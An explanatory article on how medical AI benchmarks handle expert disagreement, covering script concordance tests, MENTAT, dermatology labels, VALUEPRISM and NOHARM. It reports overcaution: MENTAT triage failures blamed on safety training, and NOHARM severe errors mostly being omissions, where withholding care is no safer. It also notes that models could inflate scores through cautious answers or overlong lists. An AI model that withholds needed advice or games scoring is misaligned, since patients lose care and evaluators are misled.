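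Experts don't get full marks on such a test either. Another doctor from the same pool would earn, on average, 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.77 points on this question. Real scores can be similar. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reported mean scores of 76.7 for specialists, 71.2 for residents and 51.6 for medical students, after the test was cut from 90 questions to 70. A model that scored 70 on that test would therefore be close to the residents' mean, although 70% on an ordinary exam might look mediocre.

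In 2025 McCoy and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* that gave 750 of these questions to ten language models. The questions came from ten sets covering several specialties and countries, and 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully qualified) physicians had answered them too. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the study, gives these scores:

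| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, beat the reasoning model o1-preview by almost six points. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the February 2025 version of the study, found nearly the same gap and called it surprising. According to the summary, reasoning models chose strong, definitive answers too often, and models failed to identify when a new fact should leave the hypothesis unchanged. Newer models have replaced all of these, but developers can repeat the test because *Medmarks* has added the 750 questions to its suite.

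### Popular answers and cautious answers

Critics of script concordance tests object that the most popular answer may be wrong. Suppose research has shown that a physical sign is equally common in people with and without a disease. Finding the sign doesn't make the disease more or less likely, so the right answer is 0. If six of ten experts believe the sign supports the diagnosis and answer +1, while the other four know the research and answer 0, the right answer scores 0.67 and the wrong one scores 1. Panel scoring makes sense only for questions that the evidence doesn't settle. Question writers should remove questions that the evidence does settle, or score them against a single correct answer.

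Another criticism is that candidates can gain by choosing cautious answers. Imagine two questions, each with ten experts on the panel:

| Answer | Votes on the first question | Credit | Votes on the second question | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.33 |
| +1 | 4 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.00 |
| +2 | 5 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.33 |

A candidate who knows only that both facts support the diagnosis earns 1.8 points by answering +1 twice, but 1.33 by answering +2 twice. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, simulated random guessing on three published tests and found that it scored two standard deviations below the real candidates' average. Someone who understands the direction of the evidence but always avoids the ends of the scale can score much higher.

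This complicates the finding that language models are overconfident. A model that agrees with the panel about the medicine will still lose points if it uses +2 more freely than the panel does. In Custers' description, +2 also means that the diagnosis becomes almost certain, while in *Medmarks* it means "much more likely". A test result that raises the chance of a disease from 1% to 20% makes it much more likely but far from certain, so it would be rated +2 only under the second wording. Scoring only the direction of each answer, as less likely, unchanged or more likely, would show how much of the models' deficit came from their use of the scale.

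The score also depends on the size of the panel. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency department cases, used three emergency physicians because larger panels of specialists are hard to recruit. Under the usual formula, if three panellists all choose different answers, each answer earns full credit. An opinion held by one doctor in ten will be missing from 73% of three-person panels (0.9³), and a model that gives that opinion will score zero in those cases.

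### Psychiatric questions with several good answers

In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) built their labels from ratings instead of votes. Their dataset, MENTAT, has 203 questions about everyday psychiatric work in the United States, each with five options. By design, the questions on diagnosis (50), treatment (47) and monitoring (49) have only one correct option, while those on triage (28) and documentation (29) have several plausible ones.

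One triage question asks for the most appropriate response when a psychiatrist is at a gym and a patient smiles, waves and returns to his workout. The documentation questions ask for a billing code or a summary of a long report. Psychiatrists can disagree about a billing code because it depends partly on how complex and risky they judge a visit to be.

Five clinicians wrote the questions and marked a best answer for each. A colleague checked every question, and they debated any disagreements. For the 57 triage and documentation questions, eight clinicians then rated the validity of each option separately from 0 to 100, so several could score highly. The software shuffled the options and started each slider at a random position to keep ratings from drifting towards a common default.

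This produced 657 sets of ratings, or 11.5 per question. With only eight raters, some must have rated the same question more than once, so each label reflects at most eight people's opinions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8. Lamparth and colleagues kept even the questions with the lowest agreement because they wanted to capture disagreement.

Raters use a 0–100 scale differently, and one person's 60 may be another's 80. The team therefore used only the order of the options within each set of ratings. If a rater gave three options 80, 60 and 60, the first beat both of the others, and the tie counted for nothing. They turned these results into labels with a Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to rank sports teams. It gives each option i a strength, βᵢ, and sets the probability that option i beats option j at:

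P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Take a simplified question with three options and 15 sets of ratings. Admitting the patient beats a next-day appointment in 10 sets, the appointment beats discharge in 10, and admission beats discharge in 12. Strengths of 0.69, 0 and −0.69 fit these results exactly, since a difference of 0.69 gives a probability of 2/3 and a difference of 1.39 gives 4/5. To get the soft label, the team raises e to the power of each strength and divides by the total:

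| Option | Strength β | e^β | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | 0.69 | 2.0 | 57% |
| Next-day appointment | 0 | 1.0 | 29% |
| Discharge | −0.69 | 0.5 | 14% |

The version used for MENTAT adds two numbers for each rater a, an offset γₐ and a slope αₐ:

P(i beats j, for rater a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(γₐ + αₐ(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

The slope describes how sharply a rater separates the options. With an offset of zero, a rater with a slope of 2 prefers admission to the appointment 80% of the time, and a rater with a slope of 0.5 only 59% of the time. The offset is harder to interpret. With an offset of 1, two equally strong options each have a 73% chance of beating the other, which is impossible if taken literally. The offset seems best regarded as a way of smoothing the data.

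Lamparth and colleagues limit how far both numbers can move because they assume most differences between raters are legitimate, whereas the Dawid-Skene model treats them as errors. Neither number appears in the final label.

In the last step, one expert picked out options that were objectively wrong, such as an incorrect billing code, and the team set the shares of those options to zero. If discharge were ruled out in the example, admission would rise to 67% and the appointment to 33%. Most of the excluded options already had low shares, but this step lets one expert overrule the panel.

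A bigger weakness is that the model uses only the order of each rater's scores, not the gaps between them. If every rater gave admission 80 and the appointment 78, admission would win every comparison and get nearly all the weight, even though everyone considered both options good. If half the raters gave admission 90 and the appointment 10, and the other half gave the reverse, the two options would get equal weight, even though each rater thought one of them was poor. The soft label therefore shows which option clinicians prefer, but not whether they could accept the others. The raw ratings, which Lamparth and colleagues have published, do show this.

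In the version with rater adjustments, the question writer's own answer always ranked among the panel's top three options, though not always first. In the version without them, it ranked last at least once. If the writer's answer had been the only label for these questions, a model could have lost points for choosing the option that most of the writer's colleagues preferred.

### How models scored on MENTAT

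Lamparth and colleagues tested 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3. Guessing would score 20%.

| Category | All 21 models | OpenAI and Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 77% | 91% |
| Treatment | 74% | 92% |
| Monitoring | 65% | 79% |
| Triage | 51% | 48% |
| Documentation | 44% | 46% |

These figures measure ordinary accuracy against one best answer, so they don't take the spread of opinion into account. Lamparth and colleagues used accuracy because most commercial models don't provide the probability they assign to each option, and they wanted to treat all the models alike. A score of 48% on triage could therefore mean that the models often chose bad options, or that they often chose the clinicians' second favourite. The team reviewed the failures and blamed many on safety training that conflicts with what psychiatrists do in a crisis. They give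 no individual clinician's score for comparison.

For a few questions, the correct answer is the one most experts would choose. One question describes an agitated man in an emergency room and ends, "How would most psychiatrists triage this situation?" A survey of psychiatrists answers that directly. The question about the patient in the gym concerns what is appropriate, so a survey provides only evidence of the correct answer.

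Triage accuracy also changed with the patient's gender. Averaged over all the models, it was 59% for men, 51% for women and 34% for non-binary patients, though the questions and answer key were otherwise the same. It is concerning that a detail meant to be irrelevant changed the models' choices so much, even if one rejects the clinicians' top answers.

### Harmless growth or melanoma

Votes and ratings both produce one set of shares per case, and with six or eight raters those shares are rough estimates. A Google DeepMind team worked out how to carry that roughness through to a model's score. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, tested image classifiers, which predate the current language models, on photographs of 419 skin conditions. Dermatologists had labelled each case with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible conditions.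 Six of them assessed one dark spot as follows:

| Dermatologist | Diagnoses, most likely first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma; haemangioma; melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma; atypical mole |
| 3 | Haemangioma; then ordinary mole, melanoma and bruising, tied |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma and skin tag, tied |
| 5 | Melanoma |
| 6 | Haemangioma; melanoma; ordinary mole |

A haemangioma is a harmless growth of blood vessels, while melanoma is a cancer that can kill. Earlier work had combined such lists by giving a condition 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. If tied conditions share a rank, haemangioma gets 3.5 of the 11.67 total points (30%) and melanoma gets 3.33 (29%). Evaluators then kept only the top condition as the reference label. If the first dermatologist had swapped second and third place, the label would have changed from haemangioma to melanoma.

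Stutz and colleagues replaced the single set of shares with 1,000 sets, all plausible given the six lists. One of their two methods uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. The model assumes that each dermatologist draws a first diagnosis at random according to the underlying shares, then a second from the remaining conditions, and so on. For each set, they checked whether the condition with the largest share was among a classifier's three best guesses.

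Classifier A predicted haemangioma and two kinds of mole. Classifier B predicted haemangioma, an ordinary mole and melanoma. Both would have scored 100% against a label of haemangioma alone. A scored 70% and B scored 100% when the scores were averaged over the plausible sets, and the team's other method gave 52% and 99%. A's lower score seems appropriate, since it left out melanoma, which five of the six dermatologists had listed.

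Across the whole dataset, the top condition was seriously uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. A classifier's overall accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of shares, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. Scoring against the usual single labels tended to overstate accuracy. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases remained doubtful.

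The size of these effects depends on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists. Greater trust keeps the plausible shares closer to what the six lists imply. Stutz and colleagues could not measure the right level of trust, so they reported results for a range of levels. Two evaluators could therefore publish different accuracy figures for the same classifier while both following the method.

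More dermatologists would narrow the range of plausible shares, but they couldn't add information that the photograph lacks. Suppose a thousand of them split 52% to 48% between haemangioma and melanoma. We could then be fairly certain which condition dermatologists favour, but the diagnosis would still be close to a coin toss. To allow for this, the team also used a stricter test, in which a classifier's top two or three guesses had to match the experts'. Scores fell sharply, and the ranking of the classifiers changed.

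A model's confidence can be misleading for the same reason. A companion study, *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), used a classifier that gave a set of possible conditions for each patient instead of a single answer, and adjusted the size of these sets using voted labels. On average, the sets covered only 62% of the weight dermatologists gave to the conditions, lower than the coverage estimated from the voted labels.

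*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar problem on about 25,000 skin images. After a standard correction based on voted labels, one model's confidence was still wrong by an average of 18.7 percentage points. A correction that allowed for hidden disagreement halved this error to 9.3 points, but reduced another model's error only from 17.0 to 15.5. The nine dermatologists in the experiment were simulated, and the simulation gave every image of a disease the same chance of confusion, regardless of how clear the image was.

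All of these methods require the developers to publish each expert's labels. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used a public collection in which three dermatologists had reviewed each of 318 cases, but the published file merged their diagnoses into one list. Each dermatologist had listed diagnoses from most to least confident, so the researchers tried to split the merged list wherever confidence rose. This worked for only 78 cases. Those cases had more diagnoses and lower confidence than the 240 left out, so the study compared models with dermatologists on an unusually difficult quarter of the collection.

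### The distance between two spreads

To use a soft label fully, an evaluator needs the model's spread of answers and a way to compare it with the experts' spread. Some models output a probability for each option. For the rest, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state percentages. These methods can give different results, so evaluators should report which one they used.

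*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that reducing experts' opinions to one label favours models that match it over those that predict realistic uncertainty. One measure that avoids this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares the experts' shares, P, and the model's shares, Q, with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ × Σ P × log₂(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q × log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over all possible answers, and an answer with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 when the two spreads are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Cross-entropy, a common alternative, becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that even one expert chose.

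Suppose 60% of experts would admit a patient and 40% would not, while a model always recommends admission. The experts' distribution P is (0.6, 0.4), the model's distribution Q is (1, 0), and their average M is (0.8, 0.2). The experts' sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.75) + 0.4 × log₂(2) = 0.15. The model's sum is log₂(1.25) = 0.32. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.24.

The 100 yes/no cases used earlier to calculate the highest possible score show how this measure differs from accuracy. On 70 of them, 95% of experts give the same answer, and on the other 30, 60% do.

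| Model | Divergence when experts split 60–40 | Divergence when experts split 95–5 | Average over the 100 cases | Accuracy against one random expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each answer as often as experts do | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| Always gives the majority answer | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 84.5% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 50% |

Accuracy ranks the model that predicts the majority answer first, while divergence favors the model that copies the spread of expert opinion. On contested cases, experts are nearly evenly split, so a model that always gives each answer a 50% probability would get an almost perfect divergence score. Low divergence on these cases alone is weak evidence that a model can predict how much experts disagree. The test also needs clear cases, where the 50% model would score badly.

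### Fifty ethical dilemmas

In May 2026, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues compared the spread of models' answers with the spread of physicians' answers in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* Their test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 cases designed to be preference-sensitive, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different values. In one, a psychiatrist must choose between holding a patient in hospital involuntarily and letting the patient go home. Language models drafted the cases from published ones, and physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60.

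Twenty-five American physicians each answered all 50 cases once. Each of 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, answered every case ten times, with settings that allow its replies to vary. The team measured the spread by entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the two answers are equally common:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

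The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. In half the cases, their entropy was between 0.529 (22 to 3) and 0.943 (16 to 9). For 11 of the 12 models, the median was zero. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Removing the instruction to choose changed little, as about 99% of replies still recommended one option.

The models were also no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. The correlation between model entropy and physician entropy averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A low correlation is partly unavoidable, because the entropy of a model that nearly always repeats its answer to a case barely varies between cases. Even so, nobody could have used these models' consistency to tell which cases were contested.

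The entropies of 0.855 and zero measure different things. The first measures disagreement among 25 physicians, and the second measures how much one model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If one of the physicians had answered each case ten times, that person's entropy might have been low too. The result shows that a model behaves more like one consistent doctor than like a panel. Answers varied much more between models than within each one, and the study found no significant difference between the diversity of values among the 12 models and that among the 25 physicians.

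The models' written explanations were more balanced than their choices, mentioning on average 86% of the values at stake when both sides counted equally. The choices responded more to content than to wording. In three models, asking the same question again changed 3% of recommendations, paraphrasing the sentences that expressed values changed fewer than 9%, and reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%.

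Chandak and colleagues also used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to four values. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave the patient's autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The exact weights are uncertain, because the top value changed for 6 of the 12 models when other physicians relabelled which values each option served. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians was more stable, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest away. The physicians were volunteers recruited mainly through academic medical centres, so a different panel might have put less weight on autonomy.

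### Whether a model should copy the spread

If 18 of 25 physicians would recommend admission, a model could copy the spread by recommending admission for 72% of similar patients and discharge for the rest. The best argument for this is that some patients would still get the minority recommendation. This matters because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, a patient can usually choose another doctor or ask for a second opinion, but a hospital that adopts one model gives everyone the same pattern of advice.

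But a model that copied the spread would assign those recommendations at random. Suppose that fully informed patients would split the same way as the physicians, with 72% preferring admission and 28% preferring to go home. A model that chose at random in those proportions would match a patient's preference about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60). One that always recommended admission would match it 72% of the time, and one that first asked patients what they preferred could do better than either. If some of the seven dissenting physicians misread the case, a model that copied the spread would also repeat their mistake and give some patients bad advice.

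Consistency has advantages. Similar patients get similar advice, a hospital can check what the model recommends, and none of the variation is occasion noise. The danger is that the model applies one set of priorities to everyone. If GPT-5.2 does give autonomy a small fraction of the weight that physicians do, it would regularly give the wrong advice to patients who care most about making their own decisions.

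A third option is for the model to state the spread of opinion itself. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that a medical system is right only if it is suitably uncertain about ambiguous cases, useful, and under real human oversight. A model could say that most physicians would admit this patient but a substantial minority would not, and explain why. If it also gave percentages, an evaluator could score them against a panel's with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the model would not have to vary its advice at random.

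Stating the spread of expert opinion would not help some patients. A person with crushing chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance, and hearing that a few doctors would wait could cause a fatal delay. Patients can also mistake a percentage for the probability that a treatment will work, when it describes only the opinions of the doctors who joined the panel. Listing arguments on both sides is not the same as stating the spread, since the models in VALUEPRISM wrote such lists without becoming less consistent on contested cases.

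For most contested decisions, the strongest case is for a model that gives one consistent recommendation, describes the disagreement honestly, and changes its recommendation when the patient's priorities change. Evaluators would need to score those parts separately, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. They would also need to record why the experts disagreed, because the soft label leaves that out. An 18 to 7 split gives a soft label of 72% to 28% whether the experts disagree over an unclear scan, which calls for another test, or over whether a frail patient should have surgery, which calls for a conversation with the patient.

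## Rating every possible action for benefit and harm

If every expert on a panel votes for the same treatment, a soft label gives zero to both the second-best treatment and the most dangerous one. Doctors can distinguish between them by judging whether each treatment is appropriate for the patient, instead of choosing only the best one. They can then rate several treatments as appropriate and others as inappropriate.

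*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) gives an example in which an expert panel rated treatments for an enlarged prostate this way. In one scenario, a man of 70 or over had severe symptoms, a small prostate and a bladder that did not empty fully. The panel rated both surgery and alpha-blockers, drugs that relax the muscle around the bladder outlet, as appropriate for him. It rated finasteride, which shrinks the prostate, as inappropriate, presumably because his was already small. An answer key built on such ratings would accept either surgery or an alpha-blocker and leave the choice to the man and his doctor.

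### The RAND/UCLA method

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the method in the mid-1980s to measure how often doctors overuse or underuse a procedure. They could not measure this from trials alone. Brook, Chassin and colleagues (1991) point out in *A Method for the Detailed Assessment of the Appropriateness of Medical Technologies* that researchers often run trials under ideal conditions, so doctors have to be cautious about applying the results elsewhere. Trials also rarely cover the full range of patients a doctor sees.

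The method counts a procedure as appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm by a wide enough margin to make it worth doing, whatever it costs. A study runs as follows:

1. Researchers review the evidence, including weaker studies where there are no good trials.
2. They write a list of clinical scenarios, each specific enough that the answer should be the same for every patient who fits it. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios to more than 3,000.
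3. Each panel member rates every scenario alone, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 means that the two are about equal or that the rater can't judge.
4. The panel meets for a day or two. Members see how the first ratings were spread, discuss the differences and rate everything again. This is a version of the Delphi method with a face-to-face meeting.
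5. The median and the spread of the second ratings decide the verdict.

Panel members must imagine an average patient, physician and hospital. A doctor who avoids a certain operation because the local surgeons perform it badly must ignore that. This removes one cause of disagreement but makes the verdict less useful in that doctor's hospital.

Fitch and colleagues report that in the first studies, the share of procedures that were inappropriate was unrelated to the number performed. Doctors in the same area could be operating on people who didn't need surgery and failing to operate on people who did. The RAND researchers had expected places with high rates of a procedure to have a larger share of inappropriate ones, which would have explained some of the practice variation between regions.

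### Two panels with the same median

A median rating of 1–3 makes a procedure inappropriate, 4–6 makes it uncertain and 7–9 makes it appropriate. If the panel disagrees, the procedure is classed as uncertain whatever the median. A panel of nine usually counts as disagreeing if at least three members rate the procedure 1–3 and at least three rate it 7–9.

| | Nine ratings | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
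| First panel | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
| Second panel | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | Uncertain |

Under this rule, a one-point change in one member's rating can change the verdict. If the member of the second panel who gave a 3 had given a 4, only two ratings would have been in the lowest band and the verdict would have been "appropriate", despite the 1 and the 2. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes another definition of disagreement, under which a single 1 and a single 9 are enough.

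A Spanish group designed a smoother measure, which also works for panels of other sizes. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and compares it with a threshold:

threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from 5 to the midpoint between those percentiles)

For the second panel, the percentiles are 4.2 and 8, which are 3.8 apart with a midpoint of 6.1. The threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.1 = 4.0. Since 3.8 is below 4.0, the panel doesn't disagree by this measure. The verdict changes to "appropriate", although no one has changed a rating. Researchers still use both rules. The study plan *Accelerating diagnosis of degenerative cervical myelopathy through improved education* adopts the older one for a nine-member panel and proposes the newer one for larger panels to avoid bias.

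The uncertain category also mixes two situations. Nine ratings of 5 mean that everyone considers the procedure marginal, while the second panel's ratings mean that some members think it is harmful and others think it is clearly worthwhile. Anyone who uses these verdicts to test a model should separate the two situations, because the experts disagree only in the second.

RAND panels can hold another round to decide which appropriate procedures are also necessary. A procedure is necessary if it would be improper not to offer it and the patient has a reasonable chance of a benefit that isn't small. It isn't a mistake for a doctor to leave out a procedure that is appropriate but not necessary. Fitch and colleagues suggest that most appropriate uses of a diagnostic procedure such as gastrointestinal endoscopy may not be necessary.

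### From one procedure to a whole plan

A RAND panel usually rates one procedure for many kinds of patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) instead had physicians rate many possible actions for each patient, so that the researchers could score a language model's whole plan. They have revised the paper several times, most recently in July 2026.

The cases in the NOHARM benchmark come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care. A primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist replies after reading the chart. Three physicians picked 149 candidate cases from 4,356 recent consultations, and specialists then reviewed them. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and 1,000 altered versions that test whether small changes make a model perform worse.

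Real questions leave out details and include distractions. However, the reviewers made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of cases. They also rejected any case if a single specialist objected to it or to its recommendations. NOHARM therefore excludes some of the questions most likely to divide experts, as does the referral benchmark that kept only cases on which two physicians agreed.

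To list the possible actions, the team asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations in each case. Merging duplicates reduced 17,278 suggestions to 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians then rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, which produced 12,747 ratings from a panel of 29, of whom 23 were specialists. The scale combines RAND's nine points with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm:

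| Rating | Verdict on the action | When a plan makes an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | Inappropriate | It includes the action: severe (1), moderate (2) or mild (3) harm |
| 4, 5 or 6 | Uncertain | Recorded separately, not as harm |
| 7, 8 or 9 | Appropriate | It omits the action: mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) harm |

Severe harm means roughly that the patient needs life-saving treatment, dies sooner or suffers major lasting damage. Including a harmful action is an error of commission, and leaving out a needed one is an error of omission.

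This scale merges two judgments that RAND panels make in separate rounds. On a RAND panel, a doctor can give a test a 7 because it is slightly more useful than harmful, and the rating doesn't oblige anyone to order it. In NOHARM, a 7 means that leaving the test out does mild harm. Raters therefore have to consider what happens if the doctor doesn't act, and a rater who used only the RAND definition could cause the omission of optional care to be counted as an error.

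When the three raters chose different levels of harm, Wu and colleagues used the mildest. An omission therefore counts as severe only if all three called it severe; ratings of 9, 9 and 8, for example, make it moderate. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of recognising a severe harm as severe, all three will do so only 51% of the time, and a panel of five would do so 33% of the time. Disagreement among the raters thus lowers every model's measured rate of severe harm.

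### Three plans for one infection

Wu and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a patient who has an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. The doctor should test the urine, prescribe a standard antibiotic and explain which symptoms should bring the patient back. Advanced imaging, opioids and a trip to the emergency department are all inappropriate. Suppose the three raters gave these scores:

| Action | Ratings | Harm |
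|---|---|---|
| Test the urine | 7, 7, 8 | Mild if omitted |
| Prescribe nitrofurantoin for five days | 8, 8, 9 | Moderate if omitted |
| Prescribe another standard antibiotic | 8, 8, 8 | Moderate if omitted |
| Explain when to come back | 7, 8, 8 | Mild if omitted |
| Prescribe an opioid | 1, 2, 2 | Moderate if included |

Suppose one plan is to test the urine, prescribe nitrofurantoin and explain when to come back, and a second plan differs only in using the other antibiotic. Neither plan contains an error, because the key marks the two drugs as alternatives and a plan needs only one of them. If one drug were better, the penalty for choosing the other would be the difference between their harm levels.

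A third plan tests the urine and explains when to come back, but prescribes nothing. It recommends no harmful action, so its precision, the share of its recommendations that are appropriate, is 100%. Its recall, the share of needed actions it includes, is two out of three. NOHARM also weights errors by severity. In the first version of the paper, a moderate error counted five times as much as a mild one and a severe error five times as much again. With those weights, the needed actions are worth 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 points, and the third plan earns 2 of them, or 29%. The formula for F1 is:

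F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This simplified calculation gives the third plan an F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.80 without the weights and 1 for each of the other plans. The third plan doesn't raise the model's rate of severe harm, though, because the raters didn't unanimously call the missing antibiotic a severe omission. A reader who saw only that rate would not know that the plan left an infection untreated.

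### What 95.5% agreement means

The raters were concordant on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, meaning that their three ratings were no more than two points apart. That is far higher than most of the agreement figures for clinical judgments in earlier sections, but this standard is easier to meet. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant, even though they mean that omitting the action would be mildly, moderately and severely harmful, respectively. Raters who all approved of an action would therefore be concordant even if they chose among 7, 8 and 9 at random.

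The raters still agreed fairly well on severity. On 84% of these actions, their scores showed what Wu and colleagues call near-perfect concordance, such as 8, 8 and 9. The random raters would have reached that level on 56%.

Both percentages leave out the uncertain actions, where split opinions are most likely to end up. If three physicians rated a scan 2, 5 and 8 and the scan became "uncertain", their disagreement would not count against the 95.5%. The 95.5% figure is good evidence that the physicians agreed about which actions were clearly right or wrong for these screened cases, but it doesn't show how much they would disagree about everything a doctor might do.

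### The harm of doing nothing

In the latest version of the paper, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, plans contained at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

They also scored an imaginary adviser that reassures every patient and recommends no tests or treatment. It made a severe error in 37% of cases, more than any real system. A test that counted only harmful recommendations would have given this adviser a perfect score. The worst real system's severe error rate was only about a third lower than the imaginary adviser's, while the best system's was 92% lower.

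These are potential harms, judged from a written plan. In a clinic, a doctor might notice that a test was missing, or the patient might come back a week later. The cases also came from outpatients whose doctors had time to write to a specialist, so the rates don't apply to emergencies or simple visits.

The best systems were too close to rank firmly. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the clinical tools, although *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026), written by Doximity's head of medical AI, announced first place for the company. The 1,100 tasks are based on only 100 separate patients, and the analysis rightly treats all versions of a case as one cluster.

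Saying less is not necessarily safer. In the December 2025 version, a prompt that made GPT-5 less restrained improved its safety score, while a similar change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe. GPT-5 had been leaving out needed actions, and Gemini already recommended too freely. Longer answers also include more of the needed actions, so the team later added a penalty for length. Without the penalty, a model could raise its recall by listing as many actions as possible, and a doctor would have to find the important ones.

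Harm from omission can also differ sharply between models in a single case. *IatroBench* (2026) scores this harm on a scale of 0 to 4. In one of its harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 and Claude Opus averaged 0.0.

### A randomized study of 101 physicians

Wu and colleagues then gave the 100 original cases to 101 fully qualified generalist physicians in America. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with no AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The order varied. Comparing each physician's plans across the three conditions removed much of the effect of individual skill.

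Physicians had higher F1 scores in both conditions that allowed AI. The gain was small compared with the gap between unaided physicians and the best models working alone. Some physicians who could have used AI didn't, and those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan.

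The improvement under the assigned conditions is solid evidence because who had AI for which case was random. The gap between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't was larger, but it is weaker evidence because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in other ways.

Part of the models' lead over physicians may come from the test itself. Physicians made relatively more errors in counselling and fewer in diagnosis. A doctor who always tells patients when to come back may not think to write it down for a colleague, whereas a chatbot usually includes it. Language models also wrote the list of actions, and four of the eight models used came from OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.4. Specialists decided which actions were appropriate, so bad medicine doesn't earn credit, but the list may cover what chatbots tend to suggest more fully than what doctors suggest.

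### Actions missing from the list

The models that NOHARM tests answer in free text, and LLM judges match each answer to the list, according to the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the public code and instructions from the research group ARISE. Precision and recall cover only actions that match, so a model gets no credit for a good idea missed by all eight models that wrote the list, and no penalty for recommending a dangerous drug that isn't on it.

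The second gap is more worrying, because the list-writing models date from 2025 or earlier and newer models may make different mistakes. Evaluators could check by collecting each model's unmatched recommendations and asking specialists to rate a random sample. The published harm rates would be nearly right if 2% of the sample were harmful, but far too low if 20% were.

The main practical objection to this approach is that new ratings take specialists' time. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes using juries of language models to judge harm instead, on the grounds that physician annotation doesn't scale. A jury could rate an unlisted action in seconds, but its ratings would show what language models rate as harmful. Physicians would still have to check some of them, especially those for drugs and tests that models tend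 to misjudge.

### Actions that depend on each other

Rating actions one at a time works best when they don't interact. An example case in ARISE's files describes a cancer patient who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. The sample answer is to refer the patient urgently to an allergist and hold the next dose until the allergist clears it. Without the hold, the patient could receive the drug again before the appointment, and stopping the drug without a referral could leave the cancer untreated indefinitely. Each action makes sense mainly because of the other, which separate scores can't fully capture.

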